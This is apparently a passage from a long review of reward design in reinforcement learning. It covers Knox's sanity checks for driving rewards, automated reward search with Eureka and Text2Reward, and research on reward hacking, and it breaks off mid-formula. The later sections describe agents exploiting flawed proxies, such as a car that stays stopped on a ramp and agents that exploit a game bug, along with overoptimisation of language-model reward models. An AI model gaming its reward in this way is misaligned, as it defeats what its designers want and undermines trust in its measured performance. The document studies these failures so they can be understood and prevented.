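Knox and colleagues turned the outcome rule into a procedure of eight "sanity checks" for a reward function. A reward that fails any of the first five has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. They tried the checks on 19 publications about reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including all those they had found at top robotics or machine-learning venues. They determined the complete reward and task set-up for ten of the 19.

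The first check is for unsafe shaping. The reviewer marks each term in the reward that rewards a way of driving instead of a result. For each marked term, the designers should either have used a method that guarantees safe shaping, such as the potential-based form, or have a persuasive argument that the term is safe. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. Two more were arguable, and four had none. The shaping terms rewarded cars for overtaking and for keeping their distance, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane or turning the steering wheel.

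Eight of these 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of them kept the shaping separate from the true reward or discussed any guarantee. Two acknowledged that they used shaping, and one of those reported that, as a side effect, its racing cars missed the best line partly because the reward encouraged them to always stay in the middle of the track. Knox recommends writing two separate functions and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return goes up while the true return goes down, the policy is exploiting the shaping.

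For the second check, the reviewer thinks of two drives that everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. In one drive, the car does everything right until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, which everyone would prefer, it stays parked. Knox calls this comparison the most powerful method he is aware of.

The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open driving simulator, can give a car that crashes a higher return than one that stays parked. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress along the route and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It deducts 2 points each for moving fully into the other lane and fully onto the sidewalk, and 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1. Suppose a car reaches 60 kilometres per hour, then veers into the other lane and is wrecked halfway along a 1-kilometre route. Its return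 is 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison (in the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, though one of those seven was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

CARLA's progress term resembles Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so a car can't collect points by driving in circles. But when the car crashes, the episode ends and the car keeps its 500 points. Those points are the leftover final term, which Ng and colleagues' theorem requires to be zero.

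### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favor reckless behavior. In an example from Knox's lecture, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favors driving it over leaving it parked.

The third check measures this tolerance for risk. The reviewer looks for the *indifference point*, which is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

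G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Knox and colleagues apply this to a 2018 reward for getting a car across an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. They assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 time steps, which gives −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. A crash halfway gives −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, which gives −1. Solving for p,

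p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Under this reward, the car should therefore cross even if it crashes on one attempt in six. Knox and colleagues convert this crash rate to distance per collision to compare it with human drivers. At the indifference point, the car completes about 5.06 crossings for each crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. Each crossing is 0.02 kilometres, so the car has one collision every 110 metres.

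This was one of the two rewards that passed the crash-or-park comparison. The other, from the paper *LeTS-Drive*, is the most cautious of the nine, yet it tolerates about one collision per kilometre. By a rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

(Anyone can redo these sums, and there is a slip in the published ones. The appendix gives the return for a crash under the *LeTS-Drive* reward as −515.71, which is the figure for a collision at zero speed. At the speed that Knox and colleagues assume, the formula gives about −2,342. That is the value that leads to their published p of 0.9617, so their conclusion stands.)

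The calculation also works in reverse. For the intersection reward to require 2,000 kilometres per collision, a designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. Knox and colleagues accept that a car with such a penalty can learn to stay parked, because an untrained car crashes constantly. The legged robots that stood still learned something similar. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the leniency is temporary shaping. Knox also mentions in his lecture that some learning algorithms clip large rewards, so a penalty of a million may not reach the learner at full size.

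### Loopholes, gaps and warnings

The fourth check looks for loopholes and is the only one that needs a trained policy. The reviewer watches for a pattern of bad behaviour, then estimates the return of a drive that contains it and of the same drive changed only enough to remove it. If the worse drive has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that the designers had already found and closed any such loopholes while tuning, which is a point in favour of learning by practice.

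For the fifth check, the reviewer lists the outcomes that matter and looks for any that the reward leaves out. An omitted outcome has no effect on the reward, so a car rewarded for progress but not comfort may accelerate and brake hard enough to make its passengers miserable. Knox and colleagues used their own list of what matters in driving and judged that each of the ten rewards left out at least one item.

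The sixth check is for overlap between reward terms. A collision penalty and a repair charge both count damage to the car, so together they may count it twice. Deleting either would be a mistake, because only the collision penalty covers harm to other people and only the repair charge covers ordinary wear. Instead, the designer can split the terms until each outcome appears once.

The seventh is a warning about trial and error. The reviewer asks the designers how they arrived at the reward, or suspects trial and error if the paper doesn't explain. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the trained policy satisfied them. A reward tuned this way may suit one learning algorithm and training length but fail with others. Comparing algorithms on such a reward is also unfair, because the one used for tuning has an advantage.

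People who see reward design as a craft would reject this check, because they think designers learn by tuning. But Knox and colleagues also accept some tuning, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They approve of trial and error for a separate shaping reward. They also approve of it when watching the policy changes the designer's understanding of the task, provided the designer changes the reward only to match that new understanding. They object to changing the definition of success so that a particular algorithm can reach it.

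The eighth check is whether the paper states the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers gave all four in full. The discount factor and time step together determine how much a future reward counts. Knox suggests calculating how far away a reward must be for discounting to cut it to a tenth of its value. In the one fully specified paper, which used γ = 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second, that is 2.2 seconds, so its learner barely counted a collision 5 seconds away. With γ = 0.99 and the same steps, it would be 23 seconds. Knox would leave discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, whatever the learning algorithm uses internally.

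### What an outsider can do with this

The best argument that this is real codification is that people can apply most of it without any experience of training agents. A reviewer can check whether a reward favours crashing over parking using the formula, a route length, a speed and some arithmetic. In that comparison of nine rewards from published papers, the written check found this fault in seven, where hand-tuning had not removed it.

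The fault matters because a learner that still makes mistakes has to trade speed against risk, and the CARLA reward puts almost no penalty on a collision in that trade. A defender of the craft could reply that a completed drive is worth 1,003, about twice as much as the crash, so training still pushes the car towards arriving safely. But that is true only for a learner that can become a perfect driver.

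The checks also apply to other tasks. Knox and colleagues sketch an indifference point for a video game in which the player can finish the level at once or risk running out of time to look for more points. They note that nearly all the checks apply to rewards that a neural network has learned from human data, since the arithmetic is the same wherever the reward came from. A program could also do the arithmetic if someone supplied the trajectories and said which was better.

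Finding faults in a reward is easier than designing a good one, and there is less written advice on design. Knox says in his lecture that there are no best practices yet, but he sketches some. The designer picks the fewest outcome variables that separate better results from worse ones, finds a version of each that can be summed over the steps of an episode, and combines them in a weighted sum. The designer then adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as people would. In ordinary tuning, the designer would instead adjust the reward after watching how a half-trained policy behaves.

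Some weights can be based on published figures. Knox and colleagues suggest stating every term in money, which would put fuel, repairs and injuries on a single scale. Governments already do this for deaths. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Newcomers can look up and dispute the source of such a weight, whereas nobody recorded the tuning that produced the weights in the ANYmal reward.

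### Where judgement comes back in

Several of the checks depend on somebody's judgement of a drive. The comparison between crashing and parking works so well because everyone agrees on the answer and Knox and colleagues had already thought of it. When they tried to define progress, a natural measure was the share of the route that the car has covered. But this measure gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels. Anyone can now test a reward against this pair, but the checks include no method for coming up with new comparisons.

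Even the line between outcomes and means can depend on local knowledge. One of the two arguable cases of shaping was a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. In American states that require drivers to keep right except to pass, this term measures obedience to the law, while elsewhere it is a hint about how to drive. The check for missing outcomes depends even more on judgment, and Knox and colleagues call their own use of it "highly subjective". The indifference point is an exact number, but someone has to decide what value is acceptable, and the crash rates of human drivers give only rough bounds.

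The returns depend on assumptions about speeds, route lengths and what a typical crash looks like. Knox and colleagues list their assumptions and invite readers to try others, expecting the qualitative results to hold. That expectation seems safe when the crash scores 501 and the parked car 0, but it would be less safe for a reward that barely passed the check.

The checks would also be more convincing if somebody had used them to build a reward that works. Knox and colleagues don't propose a complete reward for driving. They leave it to future work to write one that passes all their checks and to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes the first three. Until somebody shows this, a designer can reasonably defend adding shaping terms on the grounds that nothing else will train, but not leaving them mixed in with the true reward.

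## The view that automated search can replace the designer

People who favour automated search reject an assumption shared by the craft view and the written-principles view, that somebody has to understand why a reward works. A computer can produce many candidate rewards, train a policy under each one, measure how well each policy does the task, and keep the reward whose policy did best. If this takes little enough compute, it doesn't matter that nobody can explain why ANYmal's torque weight is 0.00002, because the search will find a weight that works.

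### Choosing a reward by its results

Evolution is the precedent for finding rewards by search. Animals find food and water rewarding because such rewards helped their ancestors to reproduce, not because any animal worked this out. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) turned this idea into the formal problem from the first section, which is to find the reward whose trained agent does best on the task metric. They call this metric fitness and average it over a range of environments the agent might live in. Fitness covers the agent's entire lifetime, including the early period when it performs poorly, so a reward that leads to fast learning scores higher than one that leads to the same behaviour slowly.

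In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the best reward did not resemble the metric. In one of them, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. A meal stops it being hungry for one step, and a drink stops it being thirsty for about ten. It cannot eat while thirsty. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so water adds nothing directly. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one won:

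| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that copies the metric would have zeros in the top row and equal positive numbers in the bottom row, and the best reward of that kind did very poorly. The best reward overall gives a hungry agent 0.04 less per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one ignoring thirst had a penalty of this kind, and 0.04 was the best size. Under some other rewards, agents spent much less time thirsty but ate too little, because the reward for not being thirsty was too large.

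The agent's learning rule would eventually find a good policy from the metric alone, but the agent lives for only 75,000 steps. The penalty presumably helps because it makes drinking improve the reward immediately, instead of many moves later when the agent next eats.

In the other experiment, the food is in closed boxes, and the agent must open a box and eat immediately or the food escapes. In one version, there is no food for the first half of the agent's life, so it cannot gain fitness in that time. The best of about 54,000 rewards made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half-open, so the agent practised opening boxes and was ready when the food arrived.

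Both winning rewards break the textbook rule of rewarding outcomes and not means, since drinking and opening boxes are only means to eating. Singh and colleagues can ignore the rule because the metric defines the goal in their set-up, and the reward only has to help the agent learn. They also accept that the best reward depends on the learner, which Knox and colleagues warn about. A slower or faster learner might need a different thirst penalty, which one would find by running the search again.

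### Searching over weights

Singh and colleagues could try every reward on their list because each contained only a few numbers. The ANYmal reward has nine weights, and allowing ten possible values for each gives a billion combinations. At twenty minutes of training per combination, one machine would need about 38,000 years to try them all. In a practical search, the results so far have to determine which combinations to try next.

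Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, searched for reward functions with an evolutionary method that breeds small programs. They found rewards that were easier for agents to learn from than the task's natural reward. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied a system called AutoRL to simulated walking and standing, after some of the same researchers had used it for robot navigation.

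AutoRL keeps the terms of an existing reward and searches over their weights. It trains up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and the first 100 get random reward weights. When an agent finishes training, AutoRL measures it on the task metric over 50 test runs. It then uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the reward weights for the next agent.

The weights that AutoRL found beat the hand-tuned ones. Faust and colleagues also varied the metric used to select policies. Sometimes they used the standard reward, in which somebody had carefully balanced speed, effort and impacts, and sometimes they used only distance travelled or height reached. The simple metrics led to policies that were about as good, and on the humanoid task the agents selected for distance went the farthest. This suggests that a designer may be able to name one thing they care about and leave the balancing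 to the search.

The videos are less encouraging, because in a task where a humanoid has to stand up, neither selection criterion produced what most people mean by standing up. Selecting by the standard reward produced a humanoid that repeatedly jumped and fell, while selecting by height produced one that rose steadily to just above kneeling.

AutoRL also needs someone to supply the reward terms. If the existing reward had no term for, say, keeping the torso upright, no choice of weights could add one.

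### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed this limit by having a language model write the whole reward as a program. Their system, also called Eureka, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and works in rounds:

1. Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the environment's source code that defines the available quantities, such as positions and velocities. It leaves out any existing reward.
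2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of each other. Some of them crash, but it would be very unlikely for all of them to. If half of all programs crashed, a batch of 16 would fail completely about once in 65,000 times.
3. Eureka trains a policy under each working program and scores it on the task metric. This is affordable because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and can speed up training as much as a thousandfold.
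4. For the best program, Eureka lists the value of every reward term at intervals during training, along with the task metric and the length of the episodes. Ma and colleagues call this summary *reward reflection*.
5. GPT-4 receives the best program and its summary, and writes 16 new programs.

Eureka runs the whole procedure five times from scratch, with five rounds in each run, and produces up to 400 rewards per task. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight processors.

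GPT-4 used the summary to revise the reward for a humanoid that should run as fast as possible. The reward had a term for speed, exp(speed), and a term for posture, exp(height of the torso). During training, the speed term climbed from 1 to above 200 while the posture term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that posture was having little effect. It changed the speed term to exp(speed/5), which turns a value of 204 into about 3, and added a penalty for effort. The humanoid's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. An experienced designer diagnoses the same kind of imbalance by plotting each term separately.

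GPT-4 had help with that method. In the prompt, Ma and colleagues advise it to rewrite the entire reward if success stays near zero; to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value hardly changes; and to rescale a term that is much larger than the others. This advice is not specific to any task, but it is knowledge about reward design that somebody has put into words, and Eureka uses it in every round.

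### How it compared with human designers

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with Isaac Gym, and the other 20 were for a pair of robot hands, with tasks such as throwing and catching objects, pouring from a kettle and opening a bottle. They compared Eureka's rewards with the human-written ones supplied with these benchmarks. They regard these human rewards as expert work because active reinforcement learning researchers wrote them for tasks those researchers had designed themselves.

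According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks. The results section makes the slightly weaker claim that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 out of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

The abstract also reports an average improvement of 52%. This comes from a score that puts every task on one scale:

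score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric. A score of 1 means Eureka did as well as the human reward, and 2 means it gained twice as much over the sparse reward as the human reward did. Some scores were very large, so Ma and colleagues limited each to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The limit at 3 reduces the average, and the limit at 0 hides how bad any failures were.

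It is hard to say how much the comparison shows about human skill. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could choose among hundreds of candidates using the same metric on which the rewards were later compared. The researchers who built the benchmarks may have stopped as soon as their reward was good enough for comparing learning algorithms. At least one of them seems to have worked by trial and error, since the reward for pushing blocks is full of disabled lines from earlier attempts.

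Removing parts of Eureka showed which ones it needed:

- Without revision, Eureka did worse. Thirty-two first attempts were not as good as two rounds of 16. The first round was on average worse than the human rewards, and Eureka overtook them only after revising.
- Without the summary of the separate terms, when GPT-4 saw only the task metric, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was greater for more complicated robots.
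- With the weaker model GPT-3.5, performance fell but still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks.

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with an earlier method in which a language model fills in a template and combines ready-made reward terms. They built those terms from pieces of the human-written rewards where they could, but the method still did much worse than Eureka on the harder tasks.

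Eureka comes close to passing the program test on these benchmarks. It also does well on the transfer test, since it used the same prompts for all 29 tasks. With one formatting tip changed, those prompts produced a reward for a humanoid in a different simulator. The humanoid ran at 7.68 under that reward, compared with 5.92 under the official one. In each case, though, people had already supplied the metric, the task description and code that exposed the right quantities. For the most striking result, a simulated hand that spins a pen, Ma and colleagues also had to divide the task into stages. They first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions, then to follow a sequence of positions that made up a spin. A hand trained directly on the sequence never completed a turn.

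### Rewards that nobody would have written

Some of Eureka's rewards look wrong. Its reward for opening a cabinet includes the term exp(20 × opening). At an opening of 0.39, where the task counts as done, this term adds about 2,400 points per step, while the terms for reaching and gripping the handle add at most 1 each. The prompt includes explicit advice against such imbalances. The reward still scored 11.98 on a scale where the human reward scores 1.

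Ma and colleagues calculated the correlation between Eureka's rewards and the human ones over the same training runs. It was mostly weak, and weaker on harder tasks. For the cabinet it was negative, at −0.30. They take such cases as evidence that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition.

The word "principles" may be too generous. In another example, where a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 units. The formula is exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) for speeds above 5. This penalty works backwards, because it is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, practically vanishing by a speed of 6. The hand's score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, perhaps by chance, since Eureka trains each candidate only once before choosing.

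A search can succeed without producing any explicit knowledge that a person could use. Somebody who took GPT-4's explanation as a lesson in reward design would wrongly learn that the penalty discourages fast spinning. This isn't a problem for people who favour search, because the reward worked and the search kept it.

### What people know and what they don't

Ma and colleagues also tried starting Eureka from a human reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. On every task tested, the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka on its own, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest this is because designers generally know which quantities matter, which is mostly common sense, but are less good at turning them into a reward, which takes specialised experience.

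The kettle task fits this. One hand must hold a kettle and the other a bucket, and the spout must come close to the bucket. The human reward led to success 11% of the time, and a revised version 91%. Both use the same quantities, namely the distances from the fingers to the handles and from the spout to the bucket. In the human version, a term for pouring switches on once both hands are near their handles, and is worth 0.5 minus twice the distance from spout to bucket. If that distance is more than 0.25, the term is negative, so the robot loses points at the moment it gets both hands into place. GPT-4's version replaced it with 5 × (1 − 2 × distance), which stays positive up to a distance of 0.5. (Its explanation mentions the small size of the term but not the trap.)

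If Ma and colleagues are right, the tacit part of reward design lies mainly in scales, thresholds and the shapes of functions. The published ANYmal table leaves these same elements unexplained, and they suit automated search because a computer can easily vary them. But the same experiment is evidence against dispensing with the designer. Starting from a human reward helped, so that reward must have contained something useful that Eureka could not find by itself.

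Another experiment addressed behaviour that the metric doesn't capture. Eureka's best humanoid ran fast but not in a way people liked, so Ma and colleagues replaced the numerical summary with comments from a person and had GPT-4 write one reward at a time. The first humanoid moved in what the person called a "forward squat jump", the second alternated its legs but kept its torso low, like a duck, and the third hopped on one foot. Each comment led to new reward terms, and after four comments the humanoid had a safer, more stable gait. Twenty students who had not worked on the project compared videos of the new and original gaits, and a large majority preferred the new one, although it was a little slower.

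Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that people could give them without expertise. The last comment is an exception, because its writer pointed out that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso and asked for it back. A person could notice the missing penalty only by reading the reward.

### Feedback from people who watch

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes such comments central to its system. It also has GPT-4 write reward programs, but it works on one reward at a time rather than training a large batch and selecting by a metric. It writes the reward, fixes any coding errors, trains a policy and shows the user a video. The user describes what went wrong, and GPT-4 revises the reward. Xie and colleagues intend the system for people who know nothing about programming or reinforcement learning.

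Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4's first attempts at writing rewards, made without any feedback, with expert-written rewards on 17 robot-arm tasks. On 13 of them, GPT-4's rewards led to similar or better success rates and learning speed. GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements that had no expert reward, including a back flip. Xie and colleagues judged these movements from video and counted 94 to 100 successes in 100 attempts at each.

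In one task, a robot arm had to place one cube on top of another and let go. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt included a working reward from another task. Without that example, the first reward was worse and the comments helped less. In another task, a four-legged robot called Ant was told to lie down and did so the wrong way up. The instruction was ambiguous, and the user needed to see the result to realise it. One comment then fixed the problem.

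Xie and colleagues were the users in these experiments, and they limited themselves to the video and the learning curve. They may still have been better than novices at spotting the fault that mattered. Experts also wrote the environment summaries that GPT-4 received and the first entries in the library of example rewards.

A generated reward can also beat an expert's by leaving out part of what the expert wanted. On a door-opening task, a robot learned faster with Text2Reward's reward than with the expert-written one, partly because Text2Reward's omitted the last stage, in which the robot holds the door steady.

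### The end of reward engineering

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) make the boldest case for automation, arguing that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete for teams of agents that learn together. They imagine warehouse robots that are meant to assemble furniture but, after weeks of tuning, learn to collect points by picking up and dropping the same screw.

Rewards are harder to design for a team of agents than for one. If two robots lift a tabletop together, it is unclear how much credit each should get. Each robot's surroundings keep changing as the others learn, so a reward that works today may fail later. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots, and ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations. What is good for one robot may also be bad for the team. Su and colleagues think that manual design can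 cope with a single agent but not with a team.

They propose that people state objectives in ordinary language and let a language model translate them into rewards. They give three arguments:

- A phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" implies sensible division of work, smooth handovers and recovery from mistakes, much of which is lost when an engineer reduces it to a weighted sum. The same phrase can also serve for two robots or twenty.
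- A language model can revise the reward when behaviour goes wrong, without waiting days or weeks for an engineer to diagnose the fault.
- Language models learn from human writing and so start with some grasp of human preferences, and people who can't read code can check an objective in plain words.

Su and colleagues mainly cite Eureka, Text2Reward, CARD, which refines rewards without human help, and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason in steps when trained on answers that a program could check. Almost none of this evidence concerns teams of agents, and they acknowledge that direct demonstrations with teams are still limited. They propose five experiments, including a comparison of generated and expert rewards, but had not run them. They say consistently poor results would show that the shift is premature. For the near future, they expect language models to draft rewards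 and engineers to refine them.

The argument therefore does not fully support the title. The evidence also relies more on human judgement than Su and colleagues suggest. They describe CARD as using a language model to judge whether behaviour matches the objective. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which includes a working version of CARD, describes a check on whether a new reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones. That check works only if the successful attempts have already been identified. DeepSeek-R1 likewise depended on answers that a program could mark as right or wrong.

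Su and colleagues admit that ordinary language is ambiguous and that two models might turn "agents should cooperate" into quite different rewards. This weakens their point about plain-language checking, because a manager's approval of the sentence does not extend to the program the robots will learn from.

### Whether a metric is easier to state than a reward

Every search of this kind needs some way to tell which policy did best. Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that Eureka requires a task metric that people can easily define. If OpenAI had run such a search on CoastRunners with the game's score as the metric, the search would have looked for rewards that made the boat circle the lagoon more efficiently. Later systems search more cleverly. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, explores a branching tree of past rewards instead of keeping only the best, but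 it still scores its candidates on a metric.

The usual reply is that a metric is much easier to write than a reward, because a metric only has to identify success, while a reward also has to guide a learner that has never succeeded. Eureka's metrics support this. The metric for balancing a pole on a cart is how long the pole stays up, and the metric for the humanoid is its speed. Rudin and colleagues' reward for ANYmal had nine weighted terms, but Eureka's metric for it is the negative sum of the errors in velocity and turning rate. Anyone who knows what the robot is for could write that metric without ever having trained one. AutoRL's results with simple metrics also support the reply.

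Short metrics can still be wrong. The appendix to *Eureka* describes two door tasks as closing an open door, but one counts a door-handle distance above 0.5 as success and the other a distance below 0.5. Presumably one of them is a mistake, though perhaps only in the printed text. A search using the wrong metric could not detect the error, so it would find a reward that reliably leaves the door open and report a high score.

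Omissions are a more serious problem because they are harder to see. The ANYmal metric covers only the first two of Rudin and colleagues' nine terms. A search that uses the short metric will not select against jerky motion or knocks to the legs unless avoiding them helps the robot follow commands. The humanoid that squat-jumped was fast, and its metric measured only speed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found similar behaviour in newer systems. Some of those systems replace the metric with a model that rates images of the behaviour. This removes the need to write a formula, but the model's ratings must reflect what matters.

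A designer who notices the jerky motion can add smoothness to the metric, but someone then has to decide, without a search to help, how much speed to give up for a given amount of smoothness.

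## The view that the expertise works only on weak systems

A designer can only notice behaviour that the learner can produce. A CoastRunners agent that steered too badly to hold a tight circle would never discover how many points it could earn by circling in the lagoon, and would score most of its points along the route. A designer watching it would reasonably conclude that the game's score was a good enough reward, although the same score led OpenAI's agent to go round in circles.

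People who think the expertise works only on weak systems generalise from cases like this:

1. Almost every reward that people write for a complicated task has flaws, meaning that some behaviour would score well and the designer would reject it.
2. A learner exploits a flaw only if it can find that behaviour and carry it out.
3. Designers mostly judge a reward by training a policy and watching it, so they find and fix the flaws within that learner's reach.
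4. A stronger learner can reach flaws that the designer's experience gave no hint of.

If this view is right, it hardly matters whether designers can write their knowledge down or hand the job to a search program. Either way, the result would fail the transfer test on a single task once someone swapped in a better learner.

### How rare a safe reward is

Researchers call the written reward a *proxy*, and contrast it with the *true reward*, which would score exactly what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call it *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

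J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average return. In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and improving on it can never make things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms, because the ignored room is never worth more than a rewarded one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

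But even the first proxy is hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that has a one-in-six chance each day of cleaning the whole house, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.33 proxy points and 0.5 true points a day. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 proxy points and 1 true point a day. A learner that switched from the kitchen-only policy to the random one would raise the proxy reward and halve the true reward.

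Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy can be hacked. If the learner can choose among all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The example contains the idea of the proof. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions gives a scale. The kitchen-only robot is a third of the way up that scale by the true reward, but at the very bottom by the proxy. Any mixture between those two points, such as one day in six, beats the kitchen-only robot on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. To rule this out, the two rewards must put every policy at the same point on the scale. (Policies that make a fresh random choice at every step need a different argument, which Skalse and colleagues also give.)

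Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the learner has only a finite list of policies, like the eight possible sets of rooms. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result, which fails if there are only two policies on the list, for example.)

The theorem applies to any set of policies with some "volume", however small, so it doesn't quite support treating a weak learner as one with a short list of policies, for which safe proxies are easy to find. It supports the first step of the argument, that the flaws are nearly always there, but not the claim that stronger learners are more likely to find them. Skalse and colleagues do describe how a designer could be misled within a single training run. If simple behaviour with a high true reward turns up early, the designer may come to trust the proxy, then watch the true reward fall as training continues.

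They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A dish-washing robot's reward counts as hackable partly because solving climate change would score badly on it, but no robot will learn to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser definition based on an existing policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the existing policy gets. Designers can meet this standard at least sometimes, since *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its method of repairing a proxy rules out hackability in this sense.

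### Larger networks and the car on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early experiment on whether stronger learners find more flaws. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

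With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size because the larger networks behaved in a qualitatively different way.

In one of these cases, a self-driving car must join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. To see why this scores well, suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more in slows everyone to 27. The average speed is 27 if the car merges and 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, if it never moves.

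A designer who had trained only small networks would have seen cars merging and had no reason to doubt the reward. In most of the tasks, comparing the proxy with the true reward would not have helped much, because the two were positively correlated, especially early in training. In the merging task, however, the correlation was negative, so a designer who had measured both might have noticed the problem.

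It's unclear how much this shows about real designers, since Pan and colleagues planted the flaws themselves. A reviewer using Knox's method of comparing two drives would catch the merging flaw on paper, if they thought of a car that never merges. In the epidemic task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. It counts as worse only because the true reward includes a political penalty for restricting people before they can see the need.

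More capable agents didn't always do worse, either. One Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was perfectly safe.)

### Too much optimisation

Another early experiment varied how hard a system optimised its grader. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how this optimisation affects the true quality of the answers. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with between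 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started. The gold score followed these formulas:

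R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

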